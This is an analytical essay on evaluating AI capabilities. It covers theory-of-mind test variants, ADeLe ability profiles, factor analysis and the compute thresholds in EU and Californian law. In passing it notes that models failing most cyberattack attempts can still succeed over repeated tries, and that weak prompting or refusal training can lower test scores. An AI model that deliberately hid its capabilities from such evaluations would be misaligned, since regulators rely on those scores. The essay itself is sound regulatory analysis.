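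Ullman concludes that a few failures of this kind should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred questions like 3 × 7 right and then completely fails on 213 × 261, nobody should report that it is 99% of the way to being able to multiply, because it has probably memorised the small products.

This is persuasive as long as the altered item tests the same ability. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the reply that many such errors come from poor knowledge of the physical world. A model trained only on text may not infer that Sam can see the popcorn through a transparent bag, even if it can represent her beliefs. A failed control item can have several explanations too, so the tester may need another control, such as asking the model directly whether Sam can see into the bag.

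### How newer models do on the altered stories

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories on Ullman's principles, since the originals might have ended up in training data. They tested *reasoning models*, whose developers train them to write out a chain of thought before answering. On eight altered stories about unexpected contents, Anthropic's Claude got full marks every time with its reasoning switched on, but on only three stories with it off. GPT-5 and two other reasoning models got full marks on six.

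The models did much worse on two variations of another classic test, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. In one variation, the object stays in plain view. For example, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu should be able to see the flower when he comes back, but Claude, in its reasoning summary, classified the story as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest. In the other variation, the containers are transparent. No model got full marks on any story in either variation, though GPT-5 got half marks on the ones with transparent containers.

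de Haan and colleagues think that these stories are hard because they require picturing the scene, and that reasoning training has made models more reliable at using abilities they already had. The summary of Claude's reasoning looks at least as consistent with a model that recognised a famous puzzle and gave the famous answer. With two stories for each change and no human scores on them, the study can't decide between these readings.

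A larger set of results, which de Haan and colleagues take from work by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues in 2025, includes a control for the habit of assuming that a character is mistaken. Some questions are about characters with a false belief and others about characters who know the truth. A model that always assumed a mistake would get every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, came close to this pattern, with 99.5% on false beliefs and 28.5% on true ones, and would have looked almost perfect on a suite without the true-belief questions. GPT-4o had the opposite problem, with 38.5% and 80.5%. These opposite patterns can't be seen in the two models' averages, 64.0% and 59.5%.

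More recent models still have this problem. *CoMMET* (2026), a benchmark that adapts tests from psychology, found near-perfect scores on relatively simple tasks and much weaker ones on harder tasks, especially when models had to explain why a character did something. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models that made a typical error. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on the internal signals of two small models. Researchers could use these signals to identify what a character believed separately from what was true in the story, and altering them changed the models' answers. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models only match patterns in famous puzzles, though they may sometimes do so.

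Another approach uses a game instead of stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play 150 rounds as an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player. The researchers wrote rival explanations of a player's choices as equations and checked which fitted best. A player might repeat whatever has worked, predict the employer from its past moves, or also anticipate how the employer will react to being predicted. The last explanation fitted human choices best.

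GPT-5's winnings were not significantly different from those of 67 human players. GPT-4.1 earned much less than people did, but about as much when prompted to predict the employer's move first. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with that prompt, even though its predictions were worse than chance. A higher score therefore does not guarantee better insight into the opponent, so it is worth examining the pattern of choices as well as the winnings.

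### When the model has no fixed task

CheckList suits sentiment analysis partly because the task determines what counts as a mistake. Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" should not change a tweet's sentiment. If the task is to spot duplicate questions, making that change in only one of the two questions should change the answer. A general-purpose model might do either task, or it might advise someone on visas, where nearly everything in the answer should change. Until somebody specifies the task, the tester can't know how the change should affect the answer, or which column of the grid the item belongs in.

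The grid also gets very large. Ten capabilities and three test types give 30 cells for one task, so a model with a hundred uses would need 3,000, and more if it is also tested in a second language. The list of capabilities is open-ended, and customers will keep finding new uses after testing ends.

Two projects from 2022 dealt with this in different ways. BIG-bench invited researchers to contribute tasks they thought would challenge language models, and collected more than 200. The tasks were highly varied, but coverage depended on who volunteered. HELM, from Stanford University, started with a classification of possible uses, chose 16 core scenarios and measured seven qualities where it could, including accuracy, robustness and fairness. The HELM paper acknowledges how much of the classification was left untested.

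More recent suites are finer-grained, but someone still has to decide what they test. *TIDE* (2026), which splits benchmark questions wherever models' results diverge, can only subdivide existing questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) can write new questions for every branch of its taxonomy, but not for anything outside it.

*CogToM* (2026) covers only theory of mind and takes its tasks from published psychology experiments, tying each task to one or more named capabilities. This gives its list a stronger basis in research, but the list is still open to dispute. For one task about a series of false beliefs, *CogToM* states that its interpretation of the scenario is very different from that of ToMBench, an earlier suite. The same story could therefore count as evidence about different capabilities in the two suites.

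Zhou and colleagues rate every question on the same 18 dimensions of demand, which avoids an open-ended list of capabilities. They must instead choose the dimensions and decide how to rate each question on them.

### What a completed grid leaves open

Even with a full grid of reliable results for every model on the market, a regulator would not know which capabilities the grid had left out. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that commercial models passed their simplest fairness tests, and that this showed only that the models were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". The Microsoft team thought of capabilities that the inventors of the method had not, such as handling texts of different lengths. A provider that drew up its own grid could report every result honestly and still leave out the row where its model was strongest.

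The regulator would also have to weight the cells. On the four negation tests in the first table, Microsoft's model had an average failure rate of 64.4%, slightly better than BERT's 67.6%. Without the neutral sentences, Microsoft's average rises to 72.4% and BERT's falls to 57.3%, which makes BERT clearly better. The regulator could reasonably leave those sentences out, because BERT's training never included neutral labels, or keep them, because a product that can't recognise a neutral sentence is not much use for sorting tweets.

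Another question is what failure rate is tolerable. Participants in the second user study rated each bug from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in use), based on their own judgement of one model doing one task.

Engineers designed these suites to find out whether a model is reliable enough to use, so they count a high failure rate against it. A regulator worried about a dangerous capability, such as carrying out cyberattacks, instead needs to know how often a model has to succeed before it is a threat, which may not be very often. A model that fails 70% of the time at writing a working attack would look very unreliable on a checklist. But if the attempts are independent, someone who can make ten of them and check which ones work has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of getting at least one working attack.

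## How are thousands of test questions turned into a profile of abilities?

Zhou and colleagues rate every question on 18 scales of demand instead of keeping an open-ended list of capabilities. They call their set of rated questions ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. They also estimate how far up each scale a model can get, and the 18 results form the model's *ability profile*. The work appeared as a preprint in March 2025, and Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* page dates the *Nature* version to April 2026.

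### Rating the questions

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge of everyday life and of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences. The other two are volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer the question, and atypicality, which is higher when a question is unlikely to have appeared online or in textbooks. Atypicality matters because a model may have memorised the answer to a common question.

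Each scale has a *rubric*, a written description of what questions look like at each level from 0 to 5, with three examples per level. Level 0 means a question doesn't require the ability, and level 5 includes everything from "very high" upwards. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved without her knowing might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

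The questions come from 20 existing benchmarks. To get enough hard questions, Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models like GPT-4 scored below 75%. They started with nearly 22,000 questions and removed those that looked ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, which left 16,108.

Rating all of these questions on 18 scales takes almost 290,000 judgements. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which read the rubric and reasoned step by step before choosing a level. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each one, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is conventionally good. The lowest figure was 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences.

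The index is more lenient than it sounds. It is usually calculated as

agreement = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance of random ratings).

Random ratings on a six-level scale have a variance of about 2.92. Two raters who always differed by exactly one level would have a variance of 0.5, and would still score 0.83. A high score is therefore possible even when many ratings are off by one level.

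GPT-4o answered only 71% of the final questions correctly, so it rated the difficulty of about 4,600 questions that it got wrong. Those ratings may still be sound, because it is often easier to see what a question requires than to answer it. A school teacher can usually tell that a problem needs postgraduate chemistry, even if they can't solve it. Zhou and colleagues add that people aren't a gold standard either, since their own raters got tired and struggled with questions outside their expertise. They think the ratings should also be judged by how well they predict results.

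This is a good defence of the ratings on average, but a weaker one for the hardest questions, where both GPT-4o and the human raters are least reliable. The study also used GPT-4o to screen the questions for wrong answer keys and, alongside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to grade the answers. GPT-4o was also one of the models under test. When a person reviewed 50 questions whose answer keys GPT-4o had rated as surely wrong, they agreed on 32%, disagreed on 6% and couldn't tell for the rest. It would be useful to have another company's model rate the same questions and see whether the ability profiles change.

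### From answers to an ability score

A physics question might need level 3 knowledge of natural science but level 5 mathematics, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. To measure knowledge of natural science, a tester therefore excludes every question on which any other demand is at a higher level than the demand for that knowledge. This leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 questions.

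The tester then calculates the share of right answers at each level and fits a *logistic* curve to the results. This is the same S-shaped curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for capabilities, with the demand level *d* as the measure of difficulty:

P(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *d*))).

Again, *a* sets the steepness of the curve. The model's ability, θ, is the value of *d* at which its chance of success, P(*d*), is one half. The constant e is about 2.718.

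The table shows an invented model's results, along with the values from a logistic curve fitted to them.

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 98% | 92% | 75% | 48% | 20% |
| Fitted curve | 98% | 92% | 77% | 47% | 19% |

Success drops below 50% somewhere between levels 3 and 4. The simplest way to find the point is to draw a straight line between the two results:

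ability ≈ 3 + (75 − 50)/(75 − 48) = 3 + 25/27 ≈ 3.9.

The fitted curve gives the same ability, 3.9, with *a* at about 1.3. The model gets a quarter of the level 3 questions wrong and a fifth of the level 5 questions right, so 3.9 is not a strict cutoff between questions it can and can't answer. Its correct answers at level 5 could matter a great deal if those questions were about something dangerous.

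The mix of questions affects an ability score much less than it affects accuracy. With 100 questions at each level, this model's accuracy would be 67%. With 1,000 questions at level 5 and 100 at each of the others, its accuracy would be 37%, but its ability score would still be 3.9. The score also doesn't change when other companies release better models, because the calculation uses only this model's answers.

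Zhou and colleagues make two adjustments to this simple version. They add an imaginary result of 0% at level 20, so that the curve eventually comes down, and they define ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. For the curve above, the area is ln(1 + e^(*a*θ))/*a*, which is also about 3.9. The two definitions give nearly the same number for a model that gets almost all the easiest questions right. They differ more for a very weak model, whose θ could be negative, because the area can't be less than zero.

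The method works least well at the top of the scale. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives OpenAI's o1 an average ability of 5.33 across four broad areas. The rubrics stop at level 5, so this score relies on extending the curve beyond the data. Level 5 also has no upper limit. If testers added much harder questions to it, the share of right answers there would fall, and the ability score would probably fall too. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the battery has very few good questions at this level, and propose a second rubric that would split it into levels 5 to 10. Since o1 dates from 2024, a regulator would need something like this second rubric before using the scales on today's leading models.

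Another weakness is that the tester keeps questions that demand a second ability at an equally high level. A model with excellent knowledge of law but poor logic will fail many level 4 law questions that also need level 4 logic, so its knowledge score will be too low.

Zhou and colleagues also want the levels to work like metres, so that level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. They interpret doubling the demand as halving the *log odds* of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The logistic curve instead subtracts the same amount, *a*, from the log odds for each extra level. In the example, the log odds fall from about 2.4 at level 2 to about −0.1 at level 4. It is safer to think of level 4 as two steps above level 2 than as twice as demanding.

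### What the profiles show

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Knowledge scores depended mostly on the size of the model. Reasoning models did better than others at logic and mathematics, as one would expect, but also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. This was true even of some small models trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. The result for understanding other minds is tentative, because only about 300 questions were suitable for measuring that ability.

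The ratings can also show what a benchmark tests. One set of civil service exam questions is meant to measure logical reasoning, but answering them also takes most of the other abilities, so a low score could have many causes. In an essay written after the *Nature* paper, the ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks are said to measure with what they do measure. It gave nine of them a validity of 0% and the best, SciBench, 40%.

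These figures reflect the preprint's demanding standard. A benchmark falls short if its questions don't cover a range of levels of the ability it claims to measure, or if they also make varied demands on other abilities. A score of 0% for the questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, therefore doesn't mean that someone could answer them without reading or reasoning.

### Predicting success on new questions

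If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability is only 2. In their main experiments, though, Zhou and colleagues used a *random forest*, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained one for each model on the demand levels of past questions, how easy each question was to guess, and whether the model had got it right. The ability profile was not an input, so the forests' success is evidence that the demand ratings capture what makes questions hard, but only indirect evidence for the profiles.

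The main measure of the predictor's performance is the *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. Suppose a model got questions A and B right and C and D wrong, and the predictor gave A a 90% chance of success, B 60%, C 70% and D 20%. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives four pairs. The predictor ordered all of them correctly except B and C, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

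The researchers compared their forest with two other predictors, which worked from the text of the question. One was a forest that used *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a fine-tuned version of Meta's language model Llama with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average AUROC over the 15 models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones.

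| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Predictions based on the demand levels are no better than Llama's on familiar tasks, but they are better on unfamiliar ones. Their probabilities were also more accurate, with an average gap between predicted and actual success rates of about 4 percentage points on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 12 for Llama. A model's overall accuracy gives the same prediction for every question, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

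It isn't clear how much of this advantage comes from the scales. The demand levels reflect GPT-4o's judgement, and GPT-4o is a much stronger model than the small Llama. A fairer test might be to ask GPT-4o directly how likely each model is to answer each question correctly, and see whether the 18 ratings predict this any better.

Predictions were also worse for the reasoning models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, the most accurate model in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. Their explanation is plausible, but the weakness still matters because a regulator mostly needs predictions about the best models.

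Burden and colleagues write that ADeLe "routinely" achieved an AUROC of 0.85 or higher. That is generous, because in the preprint only five of the 15 models reached 0.85 on familiar tasks, one did on unfamiliar tasks and none did on unfamiliar benchmarks. The ADeLe Team's figures for familiar and unfamiliar tasks are within 0.01 of the preprint's for every model.

The four people who wrote the Joint Research Centre report also worked on ADeLe, so its recommendation of ADeLe is not independent. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of ADeLe's scales to choose a small subset of a benchmark's questions and save computing time. This shows the rubrics are useful elsewhere, but it doesn't test whether the ability scores are right. In May 2026 ADeLe's project page, *ADeLe v1.0* from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, still presented the first version of the battery. The ADeLe Team has asked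 other researchers to help build newer versions because much more powerful models have come out.

### One ability or eighteen?

Zhou and colleagues chose their scales in advance. Psychologists often start with test scores instead and look for patterns. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another, and psychologists use *factor analysis* to look for a small number of hidden traits, or factors, that would account for such correlations. When researchers apply it to language models, they find very few factors.

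*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, which it interprets as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. Zhou and colleagues report that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found only one general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. If one number accounts for three quarters of the differences between models, it is unclear how much the other 17 in the profile add.

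Some of the evidence from ADeLe supports the same conclusion. A predictor that used only six of the scales did about as well as one that used them all. Burden and colleagues also found that most of the models scored fairly evenly across the four broad areas in their study.

However, the three factors come from only 29 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the statistical fit was below the usual standard in social science, though Burnell, Hao and colleagues had expected this with so few models. The "comprehension" factor also covered tasks about factual knowledge and deductive reasoning, so its name is only a rough description.

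In the study of 156 models, every benchmark correlated above 0.76 with the general factor. The square of that correlation is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, which is at least 58%. Up to 42% of the variance in some benchmarks could therefore come from something else, although part of that will be noise.

The ADeLe Team's more basic objection is that factor analysis can only find abilities on which the models differ. Counting to ten is an ability, but it would not appear as a factor in a study of adults because nearly all of them can do it. Similarly, an ability that all or none of the models in one generation have will not show up until the models change. The result also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found two components using a similar technique, but mostly from benchmarks of reasoning and mathematics.

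The range of models tested probably matters too. Among children aged 3 to 15, vocabulary and running speed are correlated because older children are better at both, though they are different abilities. A sample that runs from tiny models to the largest ones could produce a strong general factor for the same reason. The correlation would be much weaker among 15-year-olds alone, and a regulator comparing a handful of leading models is closer to that case.

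Factor analysis and demand ratings also serve different purposes. A general factor helps explain why one model scores higher than another, but it doesn't show which questions a model will get wrong. Even if all 18 abilities always rose and fell together, someone would still need the demand levels to judge whether a new question was too hard for a model.

So 18 scores probably rank models from weakest to strongest little better than one or two scores would. The 18 are more useful for comparing models of similar overall strength, or for working out why a model fails. The small reasoning models in ADeLe, for instance, were relatively good at logic and poor at knowledge, and a single score would hide this.

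### Categories from human psychology

The 18 scales draw heavily on theories of the human mind, especially the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top. A language model's strengths and weaknesses may not divide up in the same way. The theory also came out of factor analysis, the method that the ADeLe Team considers unsuitable for AI. The team answers that the structure of human abilities is stable over time, while the population of models changes every few months.

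Zhou and colleagues also say that they drew on research into animals and AI, and left out human categories that reveal little about machines, such as processing speed. They don't regard the list as final. The ADeLe Team goes further, saying the initial choice of categories is "not that relevant", as long as researchers check how well they predict real results.

That is a reasonable standard for a forecasting tool. But if several different lists of abilities would predict about equally well, good predictions can't show that any of them describes what happens inside the model. A low score for "critical thinking" would then be a useful summary of which questions a model fails, but only weak evidence that it lacks a separate critical-thinking ability.

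### How many people could do it?

The levels are supposed to reflect how rare an ability is among people, with each level about ten times rarer than the one below. Zhou and colleagues set them using education statistics and their own judgement, without testing people. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can solve a question at level *l*, but their formal definition requires at least 95% of groups of 10^*l* people to contain someone who can, which works out at about three people in 10^*l*. Burden and colleagues use one in 10^*l*. At level 5, these versions give about 10, 3 and 1 people in 100,000 respectively.

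Burden and colleagues recommend *human norming*, which is giving the questions to people and adjusting the levels to match the results. This is practical at the bottom of the scale, where a few dozen answers per question give a reasonable estimate. At the top, confirming that one person in 100,000 can solve a question would take something like 100,000 people, and even then there is a 37% chance that none of them would succeed. A 95% chance of at least one success would require about 300,000 people for that one question.

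Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on moderately hard questions, fitting a curve to the results, and extending it to harder questions. The estimates for the harder questions depend on which curve they choose. Suppose 10% of people can solve questions at level 1 and 1% can solve questions at level 2. Extending a logistic curve through these points gives an estimate that about 1 person in 130,000 could solve questions at level 5, while a normal curve, also standard in psychology, gives about 1 in 40 million.

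They also suggest recruiting experts for the hardest questions, perhaps after using a language model to pick out those questions. This can show that somebody can solve a question, but not how many people in the general population could.

Deciding which population to use is also hard. Burden and colleagues note that a task in complex science will look much easier if the participants have scientific training, and they recommend screening participants or analysing different groups separately. For everyday knowledge, the result depends on where participants live. A question about a Finnish holiday custom might be at level 0 in Helsinki and level 4 in Lisbon.

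## What triggers the legal duties today, and why is it mostly training compute?

No law yet uses an ability profile to decide which models carry extra duties. The EU AI Act makes capability the legal test, but it presumes that any model trained with enough compute meets that test, and in practice nearly every classification rests on that presumption. California sets its threshold in training compute and has no capability test.

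### Capability is the test and compute is a presumption

*Article 51* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, classifies a model as having systemic risk if suitable technical methods, such as benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

The law then presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets the first condition. This presumption stands until someone shows that it is wrong, so a model above the threshold may still be found not to meet the condition. A model below the threshold isn't automatically exempt.

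| Training compute | Do the capabilities match the most advanced models? | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | Yes | Extra duties |
| Above 10^25 | No | Extra duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| Below 10^25 | Yes | Extra duties, but someone has to establish the capabilities |
| Below 10^25 | No | No extra duties, unless the Commission finds an equivalent impact |

The third row is difficult to apply because the Act specifies no benchmark or score. On paper, the provider of a small but highly capable model must notify the Commission just as the provider of a huge model must, but that provider has nothing to check its model against. Article 51 requires the Commission to update "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" when necessary, although paragraph 1 doesn't contain a threshold.

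Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models, but it doesn't specify whether those are the best two or the best twenty. The article's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A company's unreleased model therefore presumably doesn't raise the threshold for other models, even if it is the strongest in the world.

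### Telling the Commission, and arguing back

*Article 52*, in the same official text, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. *Recital 112* of the preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the second case matters especially for compute, because training takes a lot of planning and companies allocate computing resources in advance.

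Suppose a company books 20,000 chips for three months, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they do 8 × 10^18 operations per second, so they will pass 10^25 operations after about two weeks and finish at about 6 × 10^25. The company can work this out before training starts, but it can't work out in the same way how well the model will write software exploits.

With its notification, the provider can argue that the model "exceptionally" doesn't present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the provider has to base this argument on the model's capabilities. This fits the Act, which defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. Under that definition, a model that falls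 clearly short of the most advanced models can't pose a systemic risk.

The burden of proof is on the provider. It could not prove that its model lacks a dangerous capability, however many prompts failed, but showing that the model is well behind the leading ones is easier. The provider can give its own model and a leading one the same questions, tools and token budget, and compare the results. It is still unclear how far behind is far enough, especially for a model that trails on most tasks but equals the leaders at finding security holes.

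If the arguments aren't good enough, the Commission must reject them and the classification stands. The article gives the Commission no deadline for deciding.

The systemic-risk classification can also matter for a model that a company uses only internally. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model that a provider builds into its own system might not count as placed on the market if the provider uses it only for inessential internal processes and nobody's rights are affected. This exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

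### How a model below the line could be caught

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a *qualified alert*, a formal warning from a panel of outside scientists. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons.

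According to the Commission's page on the *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel has 60 experts, appointed for renewable two-year terms. They include Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who worked on both ADeLe and the Joint Research Centre's report on categorising models. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that is 31 votes. This is a fairly demanding requirement for a mere suspicion, but it should prevent a few alarmed members from starting a formal process on their own.

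To designate a model, the Commission has to consider seven criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces in full. Three are about what went into the model (its number of parameters, training data and training compute). One is about the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and two are about the model's reach. The remaining one, criterion (e), is "the benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model". It covers how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and what tools it has access to.

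The annex does not weight its criteria or set a passing mark. A regulator could designate a model because of its autonomy alone, or average all the criteria and decide not to designate the same model. The European Commission has indicated, in its answers to questions about AI agents, that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", which suggests that a single worrying result might be enough.

The annex also presumes a high impact on the EU market once a provider has made a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A mediocre but very popular model might therefore qualify for designation. The European Commission allows for this in its questions and answers, where it describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. That is hard to reconcile with a definition of systemic risk that refers to high-impact capabilities,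 and a court may eventually have to decide which prevails.

Under Article 52, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons. The article gives no equivalent right to a provider that tried and failed to rebut the compute presumption, even if its model has since fallen far behind newer ones.

Nobody seems to have used most of these procedures. By late 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced any designation or any decision on a rebuttal, or to have published the required list of models with systemic risk. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models, but the Commission's page mentions no alert.

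The threshold hasn't changed either. The Commission can change it by *delegated act*, a measure it adopts under powers in the Act without the full legislative process. Holistic AI, a compliance company, checked its copy of *Article 51* against the official text and describes the article as unchanged since its adoption. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus, but left Article 51 and its threshold unchanged.

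### A lower line at 10^23

The Commission's guidelines use a second, lower compute threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. Training compute above 10^23 FLOP is an indicator that it is, but the model must also be able to do a wide range of tasks. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* notes that the two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, and that a provider whose model falls between them has the ordinary duties on documentation and copyright.

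These guidelines almost certainly came out on 18 July 2025, although a legal update on Mondaq dates them to 18 July 2026. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported on the Commission's advice on the 2025 date, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives the same date. DLA Piper lists other guidelines from July 2026 but no new version of these.

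### Counting the operations

There are two common ways to estimate training compute. A company can multiply the number of chips by the running time and by the useful operations each chip does per second, as in the example above. Or it can use a rule of thumb based on the model itself:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter per token. Predicting a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

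The table applies the rule to four models, using the sizes their developers published. DeepSeek-V3 uses only part of its network for each token, so its row counts only the active parameters. The last two columns show which legal thresholds the estimates exceed.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Over 10^23 | Over 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
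| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

The last estimate agrees with one that Digital Magazin attributes to the Austrian regulator RTR. It is far enough above the threshold that a moderate error wouldn't change the model's legal status, whereas a 20% error could do so for a model at 1.1 × 10^25.

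People could also disagree in good faith about which compute to count. Recital 111 of the AI Act, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, includes compute from all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The rule of thumb covers only the main training run, so a provider near the threshold would have to add the compute used for these other activities.

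### What two American states do

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers *frontier models*, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes operations used in later fine-tuning and other material changes. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

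The revenue test makes the duties depend on the company as well as the model. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations would have to publish some information about the model and report serious safety incidents, but it would not have to publish a framework. If a large company bought the start-up, the duties would grow even though the model stayed the same.

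California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This definition determines what developers have to assess, but not which models the law covers. A model counts as a frontier model only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how weak or dangerous it is, and California has no equivalent of the EU's designation or rebuttal to allow exceptions.

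The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The bill also covered models made by *distillation* (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) if the larger model was a frontier model and the distillation cost more than $5 million. The governor agreed to sign the bill in return for amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including a revenue test of $500 million.

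Llama 3.1 405B was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost four times the EU threshold but well below California's.

### The case for counting compute

Timing is probably the best argument for a compute threshold. If a provider's legal status depended on test scores, it would learn that status only when the model was finished, and possibly later. Recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release. A provider that learns its status months earlier can prepare its evaluations and secure its servers against theft before the model is finished.

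Training compute is also easier to check than capabilities. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety. Those 38 people would find it hard to test every general-purpose model on the market with strong elicitation and retest it after each update. Checking a provider's arithmetic against its computing bills takes much less work.

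Compute is also harder to fake than a test score. Weak prompts and refusal training can lower a test score, but they don't reduce the compute already used to train the model. A provider could lie about how much it used, but that would be ordinary fraud, and a regulator with access to the provider's accounts would have a reasonable chance of catching it.

Training compute is relevant to a legal threshold because a bigger model or more training data usually improves capability. The ADeLe results suggest that model size matters more for knowledge than for logic and mathematics, so compute is presumably a better guide to some abilities than to others.

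Heim and Koessler set out most of these advantages in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They recommended using compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but advised against using it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. The EU's rules come fairly close to this approach. A provider above the threshold has to evaluate its model, which provides the closer look, but it also has to meet the security and reporting duties unless the Commission accepts its arguments.

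Another argument is that high thresholds spare small companies because large training runs are expensive, though this argument is weaker than it used to be. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million. Staff and failed experiments cost extra, but a well-funded start-up could afford the total. Reaching California's threshold would cost about $140 million on the same assumptions.

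### The case against

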